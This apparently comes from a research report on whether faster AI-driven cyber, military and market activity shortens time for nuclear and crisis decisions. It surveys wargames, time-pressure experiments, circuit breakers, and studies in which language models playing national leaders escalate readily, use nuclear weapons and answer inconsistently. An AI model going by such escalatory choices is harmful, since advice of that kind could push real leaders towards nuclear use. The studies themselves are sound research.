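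- **3 December.** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, and other journalists that it was unrelated to the paper of 30 November. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.
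- **5 December.** In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies moved the switch of their own systems "from several years out to the first half of 2027".
- **6–7 December.** Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the NSA was considering sweeping limits on such research. The rules could require security clearances and give the agency a first look at findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work.

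Here, progress by AI in mathematics changed a timetable in another field. Anthropic and OpenAI are poor examples of a coupled system, because their own models did the research. The classified networks are better examples, since they depend on standard cryptography no matter who studies it. The only change for them so far is that they have been told to hurry, as the rule that new equipment must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 was already in place. Britain has kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems switch by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse insisted that the dates "aren't optional". Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST is preparing an earlier retirement date for the old algorithms.

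The companies and governments have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, how the attacks work, when the models found them or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. It is also unknown whether the NSA or a foreign service had found the weaknesses first. Soghoian, a privacy researcher, collects several guesses by well-informed people that point to elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the two main families in use on the web, but no official has confirmed them. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, but they spoke before the British confirmation and the companies' statement.

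This secrecy probably delays attackers, but it also leaves operators with less information. A hospital that knew which algorithm was weak could replace it first, but without that knowledge it has to treat everything old as suspect. For a day or so, even specialist reporters linked the American warning to the wrong discovery. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade, without years of planning and testing, would be expensive and could take important systems offline. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings and calls the switch a strategic priority, not an emergency. It is too early to tell whether the new deadlines have led anyone to decide badly. They still leave months or years, so they create much less time pressure than a missile warning does.

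### Responding before knowing who attacked

A cyberattack between states can do its damage long before the victim knows whom to blame. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg in *Wired*. Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia nearly eight months later.

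| Attack | Date | Public accusation by the United States | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Russia, 15 February 2018 | 233 days |
| Viasat satellite network | 24 February 2022 | Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 days |

These delays overstate how long governments took to work out who was responsible. Ukraine accused Russia of NotPetya within a week, and allies often wait to name an attacker until they can agree on a statement or protect their sources. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, and that governments can usually learn more when the stakes are high enough to justify the effort. But even 25 days is much longer than a leader would have in a fast war.

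The United States encountered a mild version of this problem in February 1998, when it found intruders in its military computers while preparing to bomb Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but within weeks investigators had traced the intrusions to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. The mistake did no harm because the planned strikes did not depend on who was responsible. A government in the middle of a war would have had a stronger reason to believe its first guess.

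A victim who knows who is responsible may still not know what they want. Buchanan later argued, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016), that states break into each other's networks partly for their own defence, and that the victim cannot easily tell such spying from preparation for an attack. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure for at least five years and were preparing to disrupt it in a crisis. An intrusion can go unnoticed for years and become urgent the day somebody finds it. If that happened during a fast conventional war, in a network that supported nuclear command, the discovery could add to the fears that escalation theorists describe.

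The Viasat attack also affected bystanders. About an hour before invading Ukraine, Russia disabled a satellite service that the Ukrainian military used, which also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines kept generating power under automatic control, which gave their operator slack that the CrowdStrike customers lacked.

AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute by giving small groups the skills that used to mark an attacker as a state. It could also help investigators compare evidence from many attacks more quickly. There is no good public measurement of either effect. The indirect risk depends on whether leaders would wait for attribution, and their record is better than the theory might suggest.

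### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to military force

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict, mostly at a low level. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks with the fighting in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. The attacks had no detectable effect on the fighting, and the hackers on the two sides did not respond much to one another.

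Governments have shown restraint after serious cyberattacks too. Iran did not use military force after American and Israeli software damaged its uranium centrifuges. Albania, a NATO member, cut diplomatic ties with Iran in 2022 over an attack on its government services, and it considered asking for the alliance's collective defence but did not. Governments sometimes use cyberattacks instead of force. In June 2019 Trump called off air strikes on Iran after it had shot down an American drone, and the United States attacked Iranian military computers instead. Players in wargames have also mostly been reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force.

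One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, though, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explained why cyberattacks are poor tools for escalation in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). Gaining access to an important target takes long preparation, so a government cannot order a devastating cyberattack on short notice. The effects are uncertain, usually temporary, and small compared with those of bombs. A leader who wants to escalate has better options, and a victim seldom has to respond quickly to avoid something worse.

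AI mainly affects the part of this argument about preparation. If software could find a way into a target in hours instead of months, a leader could use cyberattacks during a crisis, and several might arrive at once. The points about limited damage and better alternatives would still hold. Governments chose the operations in the historical record partly because they expected them to stay below the threshold for war, and almost all of them took place outside wars between nuclear powers. The record is strong evidence that an ordinary cyberattack does not start a war, but much weaker evidence about an attack that disables a radar while missiles are in flight.

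### AI for defence and repair

The companies that warned of AI-enabled attacks in August also wrote of a "defenders' window". Their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), argues that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up for years. The same logic applies to the cryptography announcements, because everyone else has time to replace the affected cryptography if friendly researchers find a weakness first. This assumes that attackers have not already found the weakness.

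The best controlled test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the August 2025 final, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and correctly repaired 43. They took an average of 45 minutes per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. AI has improved a great deal since then, so current systems would probably do better.

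The gap between 45 minutes and Verizon's median of 43 days suggests that testing and installing a patch now take longer than writing it. A model that finds and repairs flaws faster therefore sends more patches to the same technicians, and their backlog grows unless they can also test faster or let machines install updates unattended. Unattended updates are easiest for ordinary consumers. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the improvement without doing anything. A gas turbine's controller will still have to wait for an update until an engineer can take it out of service.

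## Wargames and experiments on decisions under time pressure

Researchers can give volunteers an invented crisis and vary how long they have to respond, which they can't do in a real event such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Most of these studies address the last claim in the argument for indirect risk, that people decide worse when hurried. A few wargames address the middle claim by giving players an advantage in one domain and recording what they do with nuclear weapons.

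### Fifteen minutes as president

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, to study how a president would decide under attack. It is named after the "biscuit", the card that carries the president's identification codes. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D’Agostino, 2022) describes how an alarm sounds, staff take the new president to a secure room, and a digital clock counts down from 15 minutes. Officers report that 299 missiles are on their way. An aide presents three retaliatory strikes, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* from IFSH, Kütt's institute in Hamburg. The simulation ends when the aide shows the launch codes, so participants never learn what their choice led to.

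Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations between September and December 2021, with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Weiner told Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* that about two-thirds of participants launched, even when officers warned them that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false. Kütt had earlier described the results so far to the Guardian, in an article reproduced in ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world*, saying that "only very few decided not to respond", which suggests a smaller share than the third implied by Weiner's figure.

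Most public information about the results comes from talks and interviews like these. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, set for release in December 2025, so that other researchers can check the counts.

Participants said they wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. According to Weiner, many fell back on phrases and habits they had picked up, such as the need to protect the missiles, and gave less thought to how many people would survive. Haste could plausibly explain this, but the study cannot show that it did. Published descriptions mention only the 15-minute clock and no comparison group with more time. Participants could also infer from the clock that they were expected to answer before it reached zero, whereas a real president with submarines at sea could let it run out.

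### How the list of options changes the choice

Weiner suspected that the menu of strike options explained part of the result, since a frightened president may not think of an option that nobody mentions. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes the survey experiment she ran to test this. Some respondents saw only strikes of different sizes, and others also saw a choice not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that choice. Many of these additional people would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that they had wanted not to launch all along but lacked the presence of mind to ask for a fourth option.

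*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, also concludes that people construct such preferences in the moment from whatever they are shown. If so, time pressure could do harm before a president sees any options, because staff with less time may offer fewer of them. But offering more options can also make nuclear use more likely.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues found this in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the full account of the survey on war with Iran that Slovic and Lin summarised. Each person first compared the ground war with one nuclear strike, which would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians, and later compared it with both strikes. The rise in support for nuclear use that Slovic and Lin reported came from people who had started with the larger strike. Of these, 169 rejected that strike but later accepted the smaller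 one, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one raised overall support only from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent.

The surveys show that the effect of shortening a list of options depends on which options are left out. A rushed staff that left out the smaller strike might therefore lower the chance of nuclear use, while one that left out the choice to hold fire would raise it. The surveys give no reason to think that haste shortens the list in a way that makes nuclear use less likely.

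Slovic and his colleagues also varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8 per cent when the scenario mentioned no military deaths and 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000. For the larger strike, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. A conventional war that kills soldiers faster could therefore add to indirect risk by building support for nuclear use, even if everyone had plenty of time to think. In the formula for the pre-emption threshold, the faster deaths would raise the loss that a nuclear strike is supposed to avert.

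### Haste and risk in the laboratory

In a book chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that people rely mostly on fast, intuitive reactions that helped their ancestors survive, and that these may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. Psychologists and economists have tested part of this idea by asking volunteers to choose between gambles under time limits. The results are mixed on whether time pressure makes people take more risks.

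Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz (1981) gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each choice. With only 8 seconds, people chose safer gambles and focused more on what they could lose. But Diana Young, Adam Goodie and colleagues (2012) found that time pressure made gambles with only gains at stake more attractive.

In *Tempus Fugit*, Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann (2013) found that time pressure had no effect on gambles over gains. When only losses were possible, people who would normally take a risk to avoid a certain loss became more cautious under time pressure. Michael Kirchler and colleagues (2017) reported the opposite for losses in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*. They had more than 1,700 people in three countries either answer within 7 seconds or wait at least 7 or 20 seconds. The hurried group took more risks with losses and somewhat fewer with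 gains, though the result for gains was weaker.

The disagreement over losses makes these findings hard to apply to war. A leader might have to choose between a certain loss of 40, perhaps a lost province, and an even chance of losing 80 or nothing. Kirchler's result suggests that haste would push the leader towards the gamble, while Kocher's suggests that it would push the leader towards accepting the loss. Kirchler and colleagues also found that people who had to wait chose more consistently, which is relevant to nuclear decisions because an erratic choice there might be as worrying as a bold one.

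These experiments also leave out most of what a leader would use the time for. A volunteer already knows the odds of each gamble, but a leader facing a missile warning has to find out whether it is true. Psychology research on the trade-off between speed and accuracy is more relevant here. One of the field's more consistent findings is that people judging something uncertain, such as which way a cloud of dots is drifting, make more errors when they have less time to gather evidence.

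A small calculation shows why. Suppose that each check on a warning gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that officers believe the majority:

| Checks they have time for | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |

Errors more than triple when there is time for only one check instead of five. Extra time would help less if the checks shared a weakness, for example if all the reports came through one damaged network.

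### Fast machines in a conventional war

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the common fear that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to inadvertent escalation in battle. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examined that fear in a wargame where both sides had AI and autonomous systems, and players could choose how much freedom to give them. Some players increased their systems' autonomy to show resolve. RAND concluded that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising signals meant to calm a conflict.

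RAND called its report exploratory, which is fair, because one game can show that a sequence of events is possible but not how often it would occur, or what the same players would have done with slower machines. The escalation also stayed within the conventional conflict. The game is therefore evidence that fast systems can escalate a conflict beyond what the people who deploy them intended, but it is little evidence about people in charge of anything else. A RAND commentary from the same year, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), warned that exaggerated forecasts had distorted much of the debate about AI on the battlefield.

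*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), written by a journalist who took part, describes a more recent game about a crisis over Taiwan. Stanford's Hoover Institution gathered congressional staffers and China specialists in Washington to play Chinese leaders in a crisis that an AI-enabled defensive system had pushed out of control. By the journalist's account, the designers had decided in advance that the AI would cause trouble, so the game could show how the players reacted to a fast-moving accident but not how likely one is.

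Researchers from CSIS and MIT ran 15 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028 that combined conventional war with nuclear choices. Players acted as operational commanders and could recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement, according to the researchers' report, which The Republic of Agora (2024) reposted. The researchers varied whether American forces could strike mainland China and how China had arranged its nuclear forces. Players on the Chinese side were most tempted to use nuclear weapons when the invasion was about to fail. That supports the idea that fear of conventional defeat can drive escalation, but the researchers did not vary the pace of the war.

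### Cyber access and nuclear choices

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the wargame series that has come closest to testing the middle link. The series tested whether cyber weapons that threaten nuclear command, control and communications would make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. Its 580 players ranged from students to senior professionals and were recruited in places that included Norway, Thailand, Argentina and several American universities. They played in 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equal rival.

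The researchers assigned teams at random to four conditions. Some teams learned that they could break into the rival's nuclear command, some that the rival could break into theirs, some both, and some neither. Either break-in would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching for an unknown length of time. Each team wrote a plan for two scenarios. In the first, the rival had stirred up an uprising in the disputed region. In the second, the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

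No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, but in the second 9 per cent did.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear use, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Could attack the rival's command | 41% | 21% |
| Could attack, and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

If the teams were split about evenly, only around nine used nuclear weapons, and all of them had access to the rival's command. If access made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had it is less than one in 500, so it probably did make a difference. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is only about three teams and could easily be luck.

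Contrary to the standard theory of pre-emption, teams that feared for their own command did not rush to strike before they lost it. Many became more careful, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The danger came from teams that were confident. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, and all but four of them included the cyber weapon. Some teams that had no such weapon still wrote one into their plans.

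Some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders permission to launch, or planned to automate the launch. One told those commanders to retaliate if anyone successfully attacked the command network, even without a nuclear attack. These measures remove the pressure to strike first, but also the leader's chance to find out that a warning was false.

The game varied teams' access to a cyber weapon but did not vary speed. The closest it came to time pressure was uncertainty about how long a break-in would work. That uncertainty gives an attacker a reason to act before the chance disappears, but every team with the weapon faced it equally. The teams also had no live opponent to respond to their plans. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon far more powerful than a real one is likely to be, to see whether it would matter even then. Three years later, *Cyber Operations and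 Nuclear Stability*, an article in a roundtable on the subject, still found theories in this area "rife with contradictory suppositions".

### AI models as players

Language models can play hundreds of wargames in the time it takes to gather one group of officials, so researchers have started to use them as players. The models could matter to indirect risk by standing in for human leaders in experiments or by advising real leaders through decision-support systems.

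Early studies found that language models readily escalated simulated conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations where each ran all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and others, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' choices.

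In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two opposing nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 in all. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, without seeing the other's. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

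Payne scored the actions on a scale adapted from Kahn's ladder, though the models saw only descriptions in words:

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | From complete surrender to a minimal concession |
| 0 | Return to the starting position |
| 125 | Nuclear alerts and signalling begin |
| 450 | Use of tactical nuclear weapons begins |
| 850 | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning |
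| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

The numbers give only a rough order. A rise from 175 to 900 is not a fivefold increase in anything.

Payne found that GPT-5.2 escalated further in wargames with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale was 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline and 900 (between a strategic threat and a final warning) in games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with deadlines. Claude's median peak stayed around 850 in both kinds of game. Half of the 12 deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, and some models that were about to lose gambled on nuclear escalation at the last moment. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because the accident rule raised its choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000.

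The main weakness of these figures as evidence that deadlines cause escalation, as Payne points out, is that he wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios and did not add them to identical ones. GPT-5.2's open-ended games were mostly about reassuring an ally or managing a shift in power. Its deadline games included a threat to the regime's survival and the fear of a first strike, either of which might lead a player to escalate even without a deadline. In the mildest deadline scenario, a contest over resources, GPT-5.2 still peaked between 450 and 725. That is some support for an effect of the deadline itself, but it comes from only two games.

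The deadlines in Payne's games were also set in turns rather than seconds, so a model near the limit had as much room to reason as it had on the first turn. The games therefore resemble the position of a government that expects to lose its forces or its war by a certain date. They provide little evidence about how an official would decide in four minutes instead of ten.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put every version of each question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, 8 to 23 per cent of answers threatened or used nuclear weapons, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions,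 and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

A model that gives different answers to the same question will also play the same game differently, and Payne generally ran one game for each combination of players and scenario. Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2. When they added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike to otherwise identical scenarios, it chose nuclear options 4.2 percentage points more often, a much smaller change than in Payne's games. Deadlines may have a stronger effect than alarming language, or a long game may bring out behaviour that a single question does not. Jensen's benchmark cannot settle this, because none of its versions added a deadline.

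The two studies also differ widely on how readily models use nuclear weapons. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, and none of the models in those games ever chose even a minimal concession. In the benchmark, no model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. The human teams in Schneider's harshest scenario used nuclear weapons 9 per cent of the time. A game's rules and format evidently have a large effect on the results, and a player who cannot die, lose an election or delay a decision overnight may treat the last turn as a chance to win.

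In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game with AI players, over a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. They conclude that nobody knows yet where the escalation comes from. Possible causes are the training data, the wording of the rules and the goal of winning. Until researchers can separate these causes, a model's hasty decision is poor evidence of how a hasty president would behave. It is better evidence of what a model might recommend, but only for the version tested, and developers replace these models quickly.

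### From players to real leaders

Players know that nobody will die, and this can distort their choices. Some may launch out of curiosity, and others may behave more responsibly than they would if they feared for their families. Long games reduce the problem somewhat. Schelling recalled that participants came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". A survey that takes a few minutes does not absorb people to the same degree.

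Designers also choose where a game starts. The Nuclear Biscuit begins with 299 missiles on the screen and an aide asking for a decision. Of the known false alarms since 1979, only the Norwegian rocket reached a head of government, and it involved a single object. The finding that two-thirds of participants launched therefore applies to a situation that real warning systems have so far avoided, and it does not show how often a faster war would bring a president to that point.

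Averages hide differences between people, which matter when one person decides. In the Iran survey, respondents with the most punitive views on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those with the least punitive views. When a president has sole authority to order a strike, the decision rests with one person who could fall anywhere in that range. Groups can restrain their members. In Schneider's game, one player who wanted to use nuclear weapons was "overruled and impeached as head of executive". American law gives nobody the power to overrule a president in the minutes available to decide.

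Comparisons within a study are the most trustworthy part of this research. If two groups play the same game and only one thing differs, the game's artificial features affect both groups, so the difference between their results is still informative. The absolute rates, such as 9 per cent or two-thirds, depend on the scenario and should not be used as estimates of what real leaders would do.

### The experiment nobody has run

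No published study appears to have sped up one domain and measured decisions in another. The nearest candidates each supply a part.

| Study | What differed between groups | Whose decisions it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weiner and Kütt | Uncertainty about the warning; everyone had the same clock | A president under attack |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Soldiers' lives at stake and the menu of strikes | Members of the public |
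| RAND | Nothing; one game with fast machines | Players in the accelerated war |
| Schneider and colleagues | Cyber access to nuclear command | A cabinet with nuclear weapons |
| Payne | Deadlines, along with the scenario | AI models as leaders |
| Jensen and colleagues | Threatening language and the country | AI models as advisers |

Researchers could run the missing test with existing technology. Teams would fight an invented conventional war and receive a few ambiguous nuclear warnings during it. Strikes and reports would arrive at the pace of an older campaign for half of the teams, and at several times that pace for the other half. All teams would get the same warnings and the same number of minutes to answer them. If the teams in the fast war checked fewer warnings, or believed more false ones, speed in the conventional war would have worsened nuclear decisions even though missile flight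 times were unchanged. The European Leadership Network (2026) has already built a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis to study how human and machine biases interact, which could be a starting point.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough players. Suppose 10 per cent of teams would act on a false warning in the slow version of the game, and 20 per cent in the fast version. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group. With five players a team, that is about 2,000 people, more than three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited in two years. Their groups of about 30 teams would give the same chance of detecting an effect only if time pressure raised the error rate from 10 per cent to about 40 per cent.

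Researchers could get more data from each team by sending it a dozen warnings and recording how long it took to check each one. They would learn less about the rare decision to launch, but more about what happens before it, as officers try to explain more and more alarms. Armed forces already hold exercises in which staff handle warnings during a simulated war. If they varied the pace of the warnings and published the results, they could show how pace affects the people who would do the job.

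## Measures that lengthen decision time

People have tried to gain time for decisions in four ways: halting the fast activity, weakening its links to other systems, postponing the deadline, and finding out faster what the other side is doing. Stock exchanges have halted trading often enough for researchers to study the results. Governments have used the measures most directly relevant to nuclear weapons much less often, so the evidence on them is mostly single cases.

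### Halting a market

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. American exchanges adopted one for the whole share market in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in a day. Today, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous close, and stops again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends the trading day.

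The 2010 crash, which eased after a five-second pause in futures trading, led regulators to add price bands for single shares. In 2015, exchanges set each band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, at 5 per cent either side for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. The bands doubled in width near the start and end of the trading day. If the lowest offer to sell stayed at the bottom of the band, or the highest bid stayed at the top, for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped for at least five minutes.

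The bands had their first hard test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy set off heavy selling at the opening bell. The SEC counted 1,278 halts that day, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like one share, had the most trouble. Gerig and Murphy (2016) found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 such funds. Most of the funds they studied closely had their first pause in the opening 15 minutes, even though the bands were then at their widest.

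Gerig and Murphy traced the pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of standing orders, but did not test whether the pauses helped. The pauses may not always have helped, because a fund's fair price depends on the prices of the shares it holds, and a trader who cannot see some of those prices has to guess what the fund is worth. Halting one part of a linked system removes information that the other parts use. This may have happened to sterling dealers in 2016.

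The market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the details, with falls measured from the previous close:

| Day | Trading halted | Lowest point after reopening | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
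| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but the second-by-second swings in quotes soon settled down. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so the group was evaluating its own rule.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that trading halts made prices more volatile just after reopening but also brought in buyers for the worst-hit shares. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that MIT economist Hui Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data and thought the market would probably have managed without the halts.

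### How an approaching halt can speed up selling

Investors who expect a trading halt to stop them selling have a reason to sell early. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a halt that forces people to keep their shares while news continues to arrive. In the model, fewer people want to hold shares as the halt gets closer, so the price has to fall to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer still. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

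China adopted a rule on 1 January 2016 that halted trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move. On 4 January, the first trading day, the first halt came at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed for the day at 1:33, six minutes after reopening. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed about a minute after reopening, so investors could trade for only roughly a quarter of an hour that day.

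China's regulator suspended the stock market circuit breaker from 8 January 2016. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), denied that the rule was the main reason for the slump but said that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect".

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, compared those days with a period shortly before the rule when the index had also moved far enough to trigger it. With the rule in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the trigger level, whereas in the earlier period the distance to that level made no difference. The comparison is useful because traders in a market that has already fallen 4 per cent are nervous for other reasons too. Its weakness is that the rule lasted only four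 trading days.

American evidence is divided on whether circuit breakers have a magnet effect, drawing the market towards the trigger. Chen and his co-authors studied futures trading from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility rose faster and faster as the market neared a trigger. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found instead that traders held back just before the halts in March 2020. The Working Group also saw no magnet effect, because on each day with a halt the index settled between the first trigger and the second.

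Where the triggers were set may explain much of the disagreement. China's were two percentage points apart, in a market whose normal swings were larger than New York's. The United States had made a similar mistake. In October 1997, when its first trigger was equivalent to a fall of about 4.5 per cent, trading stopped for half an hour, resumed, and then stopped for the day 24 minutes later. The exchanges widened the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 per cent, which proved too wide in 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent without setting one off. They adopted the present levels in 2012, after 24 years of adjustment.

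South Korea is now a test case for routine trading halts. Its main index set off 13 market-wide halts between 2000 and mid-July 2026, seven of them in 2026, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). The tenth of the year came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, and The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) attributes it to a fall in technology shares on Wall Street.

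The war in Iran led to one of the 2026 halts. MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) reports that Korean shares fell 12 per cent on 4 March, in the first week of fighting. They gained 9.6 per cent the next day. After a halt in July, however, the index fell another 5.4 per cent the next day. Brokers blamed investors who had to sell because they had borrowed to buy shares or because their funds multiplied the daily moves of two chipmakers. A 20-minute halt gives people time to think, but it does not help investors who have to sell.

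### What a pause would need in war

The American market rule depends on arrangements that took years to build. Everyone uses the same index, which one company calculates every second. The exchanges agreed the trigger in advance and rehearse four times a year. They also hold a shared telephone call with the regulators, which began before the index had fallen 7 per cent on all four days the rule halted trading in March 2020. Even so, the Chicago futures exchange had to halt trading manually, about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

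Two armies at war have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can impose a halt on both. Each side counts strikes and losses differently and has reasons to lie about them. A halt also favors the side that is ahead when it begins, so the other side has a reason to break it.

The magnet effect has a military counterpart. In August 2006, as the UN Security Council moved towards a ceasefire, Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon. Jan Egeland, then the UN's humanitarian chief, said that 90 per cent of those strikes had come in the last 72 hours of the war, when both sides could see that it was about to end. An army with AI-assisted targeting could carry out far more strikes in its last three days. A pause with a known trigger could therefore bring forward the burst of strikes it was meant to prevent.

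Each side can limit its own systems without an outside enforcer. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes tests of such limits in a simulated market where language models trade. An agent that had to stop trading after losing 3 per cent of a full position no longer made a crash worse. Automatic halts also worked, but they sometimes stopped agents during calm hours, so whoever sets the threshold has to weigh protection against false halts.

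Another rule required the agents to confirm a news story with a second source before acting on it, and this stopped a fake headline from doing damage. But when the check failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline still crashed the market in at least 80 per cent of runs, so partial compliance may give very little protection.

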